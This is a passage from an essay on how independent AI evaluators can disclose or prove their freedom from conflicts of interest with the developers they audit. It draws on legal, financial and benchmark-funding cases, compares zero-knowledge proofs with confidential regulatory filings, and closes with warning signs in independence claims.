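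This account is not public, and it covers ties to the audited company, not to its competitors. A similar rule would require Tern to write to D's directors about anything that connects Tern to D. This would be useful even though D knows its own payments, because the directors may not know that Tern's lead auditor is married to D's head of sales. A proof would be a poor substitute, since under the wording "may reasonably be thought" the auditor has to look for relevant ties and the directors have to judge them.

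### McKinsey's bankruptcy clients

American bankruptcy courts have most directly tested whether an adviser can refuse to name its clients. McKinsey, a consulting firm with clients in most large industries, also advised companies in bankruptcy. Rule 2014 of the federal bankruptcy rules requires anyone seeking such work to file a sworn statement of all their connections with the bankrupt company, its creditors and other interested parties.

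When the coal producer Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in 2015, McKinsey described many of its connections by category instead of naming them, citing its duty of confidentiality to clients. In 2016, the US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to make McKinsey comply with the disclosure rule, and McKinsey then named more of the connections. Critics also argued that McKinsey should have disclosed investments that MIO Partners, a fund for its partners and staff, held in parties to bankruptcies where McKinsey was an adviser.

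In February 2019, McKinsey agreed to pay $15 million to settle the US Trustee's complaints about inadequate disclosure in the Alpha Natural Resources, SunEdison and Westmoreland Coal cases. Jay Alix, who founded the competing firm AlixPartners, had already sued McKinsey, alleging that it won work by hiding its conflicts. A trial judge dismissed the suit in 2019, but an appeals court revived it in 2022.

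A zero-knowledge proof would not have helped McKinsey much. A large bankruptcy can have thousands of interested parties. If there were 2,000 and McKinsey had ties to 60 of them, it could have proved that the other 1,940 were not its clients, but the concern was about the 60. McKinsey might also have proved that no interested party supplied more than, say, 1% of its income. That would have been informative, but the disclosure rule covers all connections, however small, because the court, rather than the adviser, decides which ones matter.

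This is the clearest limit on using thresholds. A proof that D's fee is below 15% can replace the exact figure when a rule-maker has already decided that only larger shares matter. A judge or regulator who wants to decide case by case needs the facts. Any proof about clients would also have missed the MIO investments, because a company that a consultant's fund invests in isn't the consultant's client.

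Cryptography could have helped with one smaller problem. McKinsey disclosed more names over time, so outsiders couldn't tell which connections it had known about when it swore to its first statement. A cryptographic commitment to its full client list at the start would have let an inspector check later what it had known.

The case is most relevant to firms like Accenture, which have so many clients that some connection to D's investors, suppliers or rivals is almost inevitable. Making such a firm list every connection would be expensive, and readers might overlook the few important entries. A better rule for AI audits would specify which types of tie matter and require names only for those.

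### An arbitrator's second appointment

In *Halliburton v Chubb*, the UK Supreme Court had to reconcile an arbitrator's duty to disclose with a duty of confidentiality. Halliburton had cemented the well beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig, and it settled claims for about $1.1 billion after the rig exploded in 2010. Its insurer, Chubb, refused to cover the cost, and the dispute went to private arbitration in London. In June 2015, the High Court appointed Kenneth Rokison, one of Chubb's candidates, to chair the panel. Rokison disclosed that he had sat, and was still sitting, in other cases involving Chubb.

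Six months later, he accepted an appointment from Chubb in its dispute with Transocean, the owner of the rig, over the same disaster. He told Transocean about the Halliburton case but didn't tell Halliburton about the Transocean one. Halliburton found out in November 2016 and asked the courts to remove him. It complained that Chubb could learn how he responded to evidence and arguments in one case and use this in the other, while Halliburton couldn't. Chubb was also paying him for additional work.

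In November 2020, the Supreme Court held that an arbitrator has a legal duty to disclose facts that might reasonably raise justifiable doubts about impartiality, and that Rokison had breached it. But the court refused to remove him, reasoning that a fair-minded observer who knew all the facts would not have seen a real possibility of bias, partly because the law on disclosure had been unclear at the time. Parliament has since written the duty into the Arbitration Act 2025.

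The court's answer on confidentiality is the most useful part for evaluators. In this type of insurance arbitration, an arbitrator may reveal that another case exists and name the party common to both without express permission. Rokison could have told Halliburton that Chubb wanted to appoint him in another case about the same incident, without naming Transocean or describing its arguments. If disclosing more requires consent and a party refuses, the arbitrator must decline the second appointment.

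Rokison could not have proved in December 2015 that he had no other case about the disaster, because he had just accepted one. He might have been able to prove it six months earlier, but Halliburton could then have relied on that proof long after it stopped being true. If he had been required to renew the proof every quarter, the first missed renewal would have alerted Halliburton perhaps ten months before it found out, but Halliburton would still have had to ask what had changed. Rokison could have told Halliburton about the new case sooner, and in more detail, in a two-sentence letter.

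The judgment suggests a refinement to the line between absent and existing ties. When a tie exists, readers need the name of the party that creates the conflict, but not of everyone else involved. Suppose Tern tests a hospital's diagnostic software, and D pays the bill because it built the underlying model. Tern should disclose that D is paying for other work, how much, and what the work is. It can leave out the hospital. (Leaving out a name doesn't always hide it. Anyone who heard about a second Deepwater Horizon case could have guessed that Transocean or BP was involved.)

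### The benchmark that OpenAI paid for

The best-known dispute of this kind in AI concerns a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, several hundred original mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped write. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

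Some of the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying. After complaints in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said that Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He admitted that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for permission to tell contributors. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on them, and that Epoch AI was keeping a separate set of problems to check for such training.

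The confidentiality clause in this case protected the developer whose model the benchmark would test, so the hidden client was D itself. Epoch AI could not have proved that OpenAI wasn't a funder. If benchmark publishers had been required to either prove this or name the funder, Epoch AI would have had to refuse the clause. The requirement would have worked just as well with a signed statement in place of the proof.

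Readers would have needed more than the funder's name. A mathematician deciding whether to contribute would want to know that OpenAI could see the problems. Someone reading the o3 result would want to know about OpenAI's access to the solutions, its promise not to train on them, and the problems held back from it. Cryptography could have supported a small part of this disclosure. If Epoch AI had published a commitment to the held-back problems before testing o3, it could have shown later that it hadn't chosen them to suit the result, but not that nobody had sent them to OpenAI.

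### Confidentiality clauses and advance consent

An evaluator that takes disclosure seriously may already have signed contracts that forbid it. Outsiders often can't see those contracts. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) compares twelve evaluation projects and judges their independence from observable signs because the contract terms were secret.

Confidentiality agreements like OpenAI's make an exception for legal duties to disclose. AEF-1 is voluntary, so an evaluator that named a client to comply with it couldn't rely on that exception. Nor does the exception cover disclosures made to follow the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which asks evaluators to "disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest" and to be open about the broader terms of each evaluation. The Forum recognises that evaluators can't do this alone and asks developers to help make it possible.

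The practical solution is to get consent before the work starts, when the evaluator can still decline the job. Tern could add a clause to each new client's contract allowing it to disclose the client's name, the type of work, the approximate fee and any steps Tern took to separate the two jobs, if an independence rule requires it. To protect an unannounced model, the clause could delay public disclosure until the model is released or a fixed date, whichever comes first. The fixed date matters because the developer might cancel the model. The regulator could receive the name immediately.

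Many clients would probably agree to be named. In October 2026, Anthropic named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as its evaluators and mentioned early discussions with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Transluce announced its pilot with OpenAI three days before OpenAI published its list of assessors. A bank or a ministry may be more reluctant, but a bank with no stake in D rarely creates a conflict that Tern would have to report.

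Tern should ask for the right to disclose the terms of the work as well as the client's name. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) told readers that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the text, that it made no redactions, and that their conclusions didn't change while Anthropic reviewed the text. A reader who knew only that METR had reviewed Anthropic's report would not have known that Anthropic could block an unfavourable review.

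### Disclosure without a name

Existing clients may refuse consent, and Tern can't rewrite old contracts on its own. It can sometimes publish a category or an amount instead.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, for example, reports that 6% of Transluce's revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. No money came directly from an AI developer. Transluce also promises to say whether a developer paid for an evaluation, and to disclose free resources such as computing credits.

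A proof about client payments would have hidden these donations. Transluce could truthfully have proved that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic paid it anything in 2025, although their employees supplied 38% of its revenue. If the donations came from many people, the donors' names matter less than the total from each company's employees. But if one founder gave most of the 32%, readers would want to know who.

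| Form of disclosure | Example | What readers still can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| Name, amount and remedy | The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million grant to SecureBio | Whether the remedy works |
| Name without details | Epoch AI's first acknowledgement of OpenAI | Access, amount and conditions |
| Category and share | Transluce's 32% from Anthropic employees | Whether a few senior people gave most of it |
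| Procedure | Apollo Research's rule on recusal | How often it applies, and to whom |
| Answer to a fixed question | "No" on the AEF-1 checklist | Ties that the question leaves out |

A zero-knowledge proof can make an anonymous disclosure more trustworthy. Suppose one of D's nine rivals paid Tern $2.0 million last year, a quarter of its $8.0 million income, and won't let Tern use its name. Tern could publish: "One of D's direct competitors supplied between 20% and 30% of our income, and nobody who worked for it is on the audit team." Tern can prove the first half from the ledger its accountant signed, so readers don't have to take Tern's word for that part.

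1. The regulator publishes the nine rivals' company codes, c<sub>1</sub> to c<sub>9</sub>. Tern keeps the client's code, a, hidden and proves that (a − c<sub>1</sub>)(a − c<sub>2</sub>)…(a − c<sub>9</sub>) = 0. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so a must be one of the nine codes.
2. Let f be the client's payments and T Tern's total income. Tern uses range proofs to show that 100f − 20T and 30T − 100f are not negative. In millions of dollars, both equal 40.
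3. Tern proves that a and f come from the same client's entry in the ledger. Otherwise it could combine a rival's code with a bank's fee.

The second half of the sentence needs evidence from elsewhere, such as signed timesheets for both jobs.

Disclosing a category instead of a name works best when the category explains most of the conflict. An evaluator that depends on one of D's rivals may have a reason to be harsh on D, whichever rival it is. But readers can't see any other connection between the hidden company and D, such as a lawsuit against D or a plan to buy it. The category also has to be large enough. "One of D's two largest shareholders" is almost a name, and "a company in D's group" hides nothing that matters.

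Each time Tern publishes the same sentence about another developer's competitors, fewer developers could be the client, as with repeated proofs of absence. If only three developers spend $2 million a year on outside testing, two such statements could identify the client. Tern should warn the client of this before publishing anything.

If the client won't accept even an anonymous description of a conflict that readers need to know about, Tern has to give up one of the two jobs, usually the audit of D, because Tern signed the other contract first. The Supreme Court reached the same result for arbitrators, and the American Bar Association's model rules reach it for lawyers. Under those rules, if one client won't let a lawyer disclose what a second client needs to know before accepting a conflict, the lawyer can't ask the second client to accept it.

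## Choosing between a proof, a confidential filing and open disclosure

An evaluator with no disqualifying tie still has to convince others of that, and a zero-knowledge proof is one way to do it. Tern could also publish its client list, swear that it has no conflict, file the list confidentially with an oversight body, or let a trusted reviewer read the list and say only whether it shows a conflict.

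| Method | Who learns the clients' names | Whom outsiders have to trust | Who can weigh an unusual tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open list | Everyone | Tern, though clients and former staff may notice a missing name | Any reader |
| Sworn statement | Nobody new | Tern's officer | Only Tern |
| Confidential filing | The oversight body | Tern's officer and the body's inspectors | The body |
| Reviewer's yes or no | The reviewer | The reviewer, and whoever chose the reviewer | The reviewer |
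| Zero-knowledge proof | The accountant who signs the ledger | The accountant and the software | Nobody |

Tern would probably prefer the sworn statement, which takes an afternoon and doesn't reveal the list to anyone. It is also the easiest option to fake, so its value depends on the penalty for lying.

D's board needs to know that the audit will withstand scrutiny, but it shouldn't see Tern's client list, which may include D's competitors. A sworn statement suits the board fairly well, provided the contract requires Tern to refund its $0.96 million fee and pay for a replacement audit if the statement proves false. A reviewer's answer would be better evidence and still wouldn't reveal any client names to the board.

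A filing is the most useful option for a regulator, because a regulator that thinks of a new question in June can look for the answer in a list that Tern filed in January. A proof covers only the question chosen before it was made.

The reviewer can also use judgement, for example by noticing that a "conference sponsorship" was really a consulting fee. But an evaluator that chooses its own reviewer can look for a lenient one, so the regulator or some other outsider should choose the reviewer.

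### How credit rating agencies report their customers

American credit rating agencies provide the best working example of confidential filing. They have much the same conflict of interest as AI evaluators, because the companies that want ratings usually choose and pay the agency. Since 2007, registered agencies have had to give the SEC a confidential list of their largest customers.

The list names the 20 issuers and subscribers that brought in the most revenue that year, with the amount from each. (An issuer sells securities, such as bonds, that the agency rates, and a subscriber pays to read the ratings.) Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the agency must add any underwriter or rated borrower that brought in at least as much as the twentieth name. It must count revenue from every product and service, including those unrelated to ratings, such as consulting. Tern has only thirteen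 clients, so a similar list would include them all. The list would need an extra line for free model use, which isn't revenue.

The public doesn't see the list, because the agency marks each page "Confidential Treatment Requested" and the SEC then keeps it confidential as far as the law permits. On its public registration form, the agency has to disclose only the types of conflict it has, such as taking payment from the issuers it rates.

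A filing does create another copy for someone to steal. Agencies send their reports through EDGAR, the SEC's electronic filing system, which hackers broke into in 2016. They took companies' unpublished earnings figures, which traders used to make at least $4.1 million.

Nobody has to audit the customer list. The SEC had proposed an audit, but commenters objected that it would be difficult and too expensive. The SEC's final rules, *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2007), require the rating agency to attach a statement by an authorised person that the figures are fair. One commenter called even this unnecessary because filing a false report is already illegal. The SEC kept the requirement because it wanted a particular person to check the figures before the rating agency sent them. Tern's proof would start from a ledger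 signed by an accountant, which is stronger evidence than this list.

But the SEC can ask for much more than the list. Agencies must keep internal emails about ratings for three years, and SEC staff examine the agencies every year. The SEC publishes summaries of these examinations on its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* page, the latest from April 2026.

### How the SEC enforces the 10% limit

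The SEC bars a credit rating agency from rating a client that provided 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year.

The first is LACE Financial, the small agency that misstated its largest customer's share of revenue. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of LACE Financial Corp. and Barron Putnam* (2010), LACE finished $115,450 of work for this customer in December 2007 but waited until January to bill for it. LACE's president then signed a letter to the SEC that put the customer's share of 2007 revenue at 14.2%, when it was about 28%. When LACE's accountant asked about the January bill, the president replied that the work hadn't been finished until January.

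A proof might well have repeated the error. If the accountant had believed the president and signed the ledger, LACE could have made a valid proof that the customer's share was below 15%.

The SEC also found that LACE gave an extra review to its ratings of banks whose securities the customer had packaged for investors. In each of three quarters the SEC cited, LACE's president changed more than 50 of about 220 ratings during this review, and about 85% of the changes were upgrades. No proof about revenue would have shown this, so checking whether a large client influences an evaluator requires looking at the evaluator's work as well as its income.

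The second case concerns Egan-Jones, another rating agency. By August 2017, its own forecasts showed that one client might exceed the 10% limit, and by the end of the year the client's share was 13.9%. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Egan-Jones Ratings Company and Sean Egan* (2022), the agency then recorded a $538,000 liability for "excess revenue refundable", exactly the amount by which the client had exceeded the limit. The SEC found that the agency had no reasonable basis for expecting to refund the money. Egan-Jones issued at least 39 new ratings for the client between January and May 2018.

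An independent accountant had audited the accounts that contained this entry. The entry didn't achieve its purpose, because the rule also excludes a client at exactly 10%. A carefully written range proof would have rejected the figure, but an entry one dollar larger might have passed. Egan-Jones and LACE settled without admitting or denying the findings. The Egan-Jones order came more than four years after the agency filed its accounts, so a confidential filing doesn't guarantee a quick response.

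In the third case, Egan-Jones asked the SEC for permission in advance, saying in December 2025 that an insurance company had requested an unusually large number of ratings and would probably account for more than 10% of Egan-Jones's revenue for the year. The SEC (2026) refused an exemption in March, and Egan-Jones publicly criticised the decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026).

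The SEC had been more generous to Kroll and Morningstar, giving them temporary exemptions as they expanded into rating commercial mortgage-backed securities, a market with few possible customers. Egan-Jones, by contrast, had a wide range of possible clients, had worked under the rule since 2007 and had already broken it once. Its ratings also usually went only to the client who ordered them, so outsiders couldn't check them for signs of favouritism.

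AI evaluators resemble Kroll and Morningstar because they have few frontier developers to work for, and they resemble Egan-Jones because developers can often redact the evaluators' reports. A regulator can weigh these facts and give an evaluator two years to find more clients, whereas a range proof can only pass or fail. The SEC explained its decision in nine pages without naming the insurance company, and a regulator for AI evaluators could do the same.

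### Who could receive an evaluator's client list

Illinois has no equivalent of the SEC for AI auditors, and Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the state's new Act describes a profession that doesn't exist. Under the Act, developers send redacted audit reports to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency, according to DLA Piper. They must also file a disclosure statement with that agency and pay a fee before they operate a frontier model in the state. Evaluators don't have to register or file anything.

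Brundage and colleagues proposed two arrangements that could fill the gap. One is an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of American listed companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The other is an accreditation programme that the evaluation field would set up itself, with several levels of certification and endorsements for specialities.

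The "auditor of auditors" would be the better recipient for client lists if it could legally demand them, because a voluntary programme would need each client's consent. Other evaluators might also run such a programme, as they run the AI Evaluator Forum, and Tern would then have to reveal its clients to competitors.

Several lawmakers want to license evaluators, and whoever issues the licences could also collect the lists. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the main proposals. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed "independent verification organizations" that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five such organisations in a pilot. Virginia is studying the idea, and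 a similar bill failed in California this year.

Connecticut's department is probably the closest thing to a ready recipient in the United States, since it could make an annual client list a condition of approval, but it may not have staff who could judge one.

The White House has also been reviewing a proposal for a frontier AI body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American brokers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Google's version of this body would test models before release. If it hired outside evaluators, it would have its own reason to ask about their clients.

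In Europe, *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) recommends accreditation and independence requirements like those for notified bodies, the organisations that EU governments authorise to check products before sale. These governments already supervise notified bodies, so they could receive confidential filings without creating a new institution.

### When a proof is worth the cost

A proof makes most sense when no single recipient of a confidential filing is acceptable to everyone. A suitable body may not exist yet, as in Illinois, or the evaluator's clients may not trust it. For example, a foreign ministry that pays Tern to test its software might object if Tern gave the ministry's name to an American agency.

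The same difficulty arises when verifiers are in several countries. Suppose Tern's audit has to satisfy Illinois, the European Commission and a Japanese ministry. Filing with each would put the client list under three sets of public-records laws, while one proof could serve all three authorities. The authorities would still have to agree on which accountants to trust and on a single fee limit, since proofs against several limits would reveal a narrower range for D's fee.

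Proofs also become cheaper than an accountant's signed answers when many parties need to check often. Suppose a group of evaluators spends $300,000 to write the software and pay specialists to review it. An accountant has to check the ledger either way, and might charge another $1,000 for each signed yes-or-no answer. The proof would then break even after 300 answers. Tern, which answers one or two questions a year, would need at least 150 years to reach that number alone, but ten evaluators that each answered thirty questions a year would reach it in one year.

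In most other situations, a proof isn't worth the trouble. An evaluator with five well-known clients can name them. One that works under a competent regulator can file its list, and the regulator can follow up anything odd. If assessing a tie takes judgement, as with a grant from a foundation close to D, no proof can settle whether the tie matters.

The current doubts about elliptic curves are another reason to wait. An evaluator that needs to show its independence in early 2027 should probably use a reviewer or a filing, and switch to a proof only when well-tested software based on hash functions is available.

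### Developers still choose and pay their auditors

Even if Tern proves that D bought nothing but the audit and supplied only 12% of Tern's income, Tern still wants D's next $0.96 million. D chose Tern and can choose another evaluator next year. D may also have talked to two stricter evaluators before it signed. Those evaluators received no money, so the conversations would not appear in any ledger.

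AI Frontiers considers certifiers' incentive to please developers the main flaw in the licensing proposals, because developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. A proof about a certifier's client list does not remove this incentive.

Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, show which proofs of independence would have helped. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so Andersen would easily have passed a test of fee dependence, though it would have failed a test of whether it also did other work for its audit client. The partners who handled Enron depended on it far more than the firm did, but neither test would have measured that.

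The objection has a partial answer. Economists have long argued that auditors stay honest to protect their reputations, since an auditor with many clients would risk losing them all by covering up for one. Langenbucher notes that this incentive fails when one client's fees outweigh the damage to the auditor's reputation, or when outsiders can't see that the auditor failed. A limit on fee dependence helps with the first problem, so a proof that Tern is within the limit has some value. The limit doesn't help with the second problem, which is probably worse in AI because so much of the evidence is secret.

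There are three main proposals for changing who chooses and pays.

**Pooled funding.** Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company. Even the smallest contribution would cover about ten audits at Tern's price. The fund, under an independent nonprofit, would select and pay the evaluators and rotate them after a set period.

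D could then no longer reward or punish Tern directly, but the money would still come from developers. If five developers contributed equally, D would indirectly supply 20% of the fund's payments to Tern, which would exceed a 15% limit. D could also threaten to leave a voluntary fund, so contributions should be compulsory, or at least fixed for several years. Under this system, a proof that D paid Tern nothing would be true but almost useless. Readers would need to know who sits on the fund's board.

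Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested assigned auditors and pooled payment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true level was higher. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

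This is the best evidence that the choice of auditor matters, although the researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much the assignment contributed. A measurement of smoke is also easier to repeat than an audit of an AI company's safety practices. In 2010, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain complex securities, but in the final law Congress only asked the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

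Random assignment would work badly across the field of AI evaluators, because a specialist in biological risks can't replace one in interpretability. The assigning body would have to draw from a shortlist for each type of audit, after removing anyone with a tie to D. It might need to check ten evaluators against ten developers every quarter, or 400 checks a year. Proofs could do this with little effort, but if the evaluators trusted the assigning body, it could read their lists instead.

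AI Frontiers favors requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a model's danger, so it has a reason to hire a strict evaluator. Tern would then work for D's insurer, and the conflict-of-interest rules would have to cover Tern's ties to both the insurer and D.

Insurers may not want to cover AI. Brundage and colleagues report that some have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and urge governments to decide these requests quickly. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI, unlike a car accident, could cause harm on a global scale, and that insurance needs the support of strong liability laws. Insurers also have less incentive to prevent the worst disasters, because an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion. Developers would choose their own insurers,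 and might prefer one that asked few questions.

Pooled payment with assignment from a short list seems the most promising of these, mainly because of the Gujarat results. Until somebody sets it up, limits on fees and other business are worth having, as long as nobody presents them as a complete solution.

### A procedure that combines the methods

An evaluator like Tern can use each method for the part it suits best. The steps below assume there is a regulator with the legal power to demand the list.

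1. Before they sign the audit contract, Tern and D each send the regulator a signed statement of their ties to the other. The regulator supplies the list of companies in D's group.
2. Tern files its full client list, with the amount each client paid, any free model use, its large donors and shareholders, and the audit team's financial interests. Its accountant matches the list to bank receipts. Tern also gives the regulator a commitment to the list, so that an inspector can later detect changes.
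3. The regulator decides about ties that need judgement. If it grants an exception, it publishes the reasons, as the SEC does.
4. If other verifiers can't see the filing, such as regulators abroad, Tern proves two things to them: that D's fee is within the limit, and that no rival of D supplies more than a fixed share of its income. If there are no such verifiers, Tern skips this step.
5. With the audit report, Tern publishes any real conflicts by name, its income by category, the limit and period that applied, and D's rights to redact or delay the report. It also says who checked its independence, and when.
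6. Tern reports new ties to the regulator within a few days. It files a new list within 90 days of the end of each financial year, the deadline that rating agencies have. When the audit ends, Tern and D sign again to cover the whole period of the work.

If there is no regulator, an outside accountant can fill that role in steps 1 to 3, as long as neither Tern nor D chooses the accountant. Tern would need its clients' consent to show the accountant the list. A small nonprofit with well-known clients can publish its list and skip the commitment and the proofs.

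D's board can ask for most of this today, because it needs no new law to put the signed statements, the outside accountant and the publication terms in the audit contract.

### Warning signs in a claim of independence

Most readers will never see the filing or run the proof software, but they can learn a good deal from how an evaluator words its claim. Any of the following should prompt a question.

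- The claim gives no limit, period or list of companies. "We are financially independent of D" could mean that D supplied 2% of the evaluator's income or 40%.
- The figure is at the limit or just below it. Egan-Jones's accounts put its client at exactly 10%, and Gujarat's auditors reported many readings slightly under the legal maximum.
- The share is based on bills or payments instead of the work done that year. This is how LACE turned 28% into 14.2%.
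- The evaluator says that it has "cryptographic proof" but doesn't say who signed the underlying records. It may have written them itself.
- The claim covers payments only, although the developer also supplies free computing, or a foundation or group of employees close to it makes donations.
- The evaluator publishes a proof for some audits and not for others, or an annual statement fails to appear.
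- The evaluator recently changed its accountant or its financial year. There may be an innocent reason, but either change can move income from one report to another.
- The report doesn't say whether the developer could veto or redact it. An evaluator can have no other business with D at all and still have published only what D allowed.
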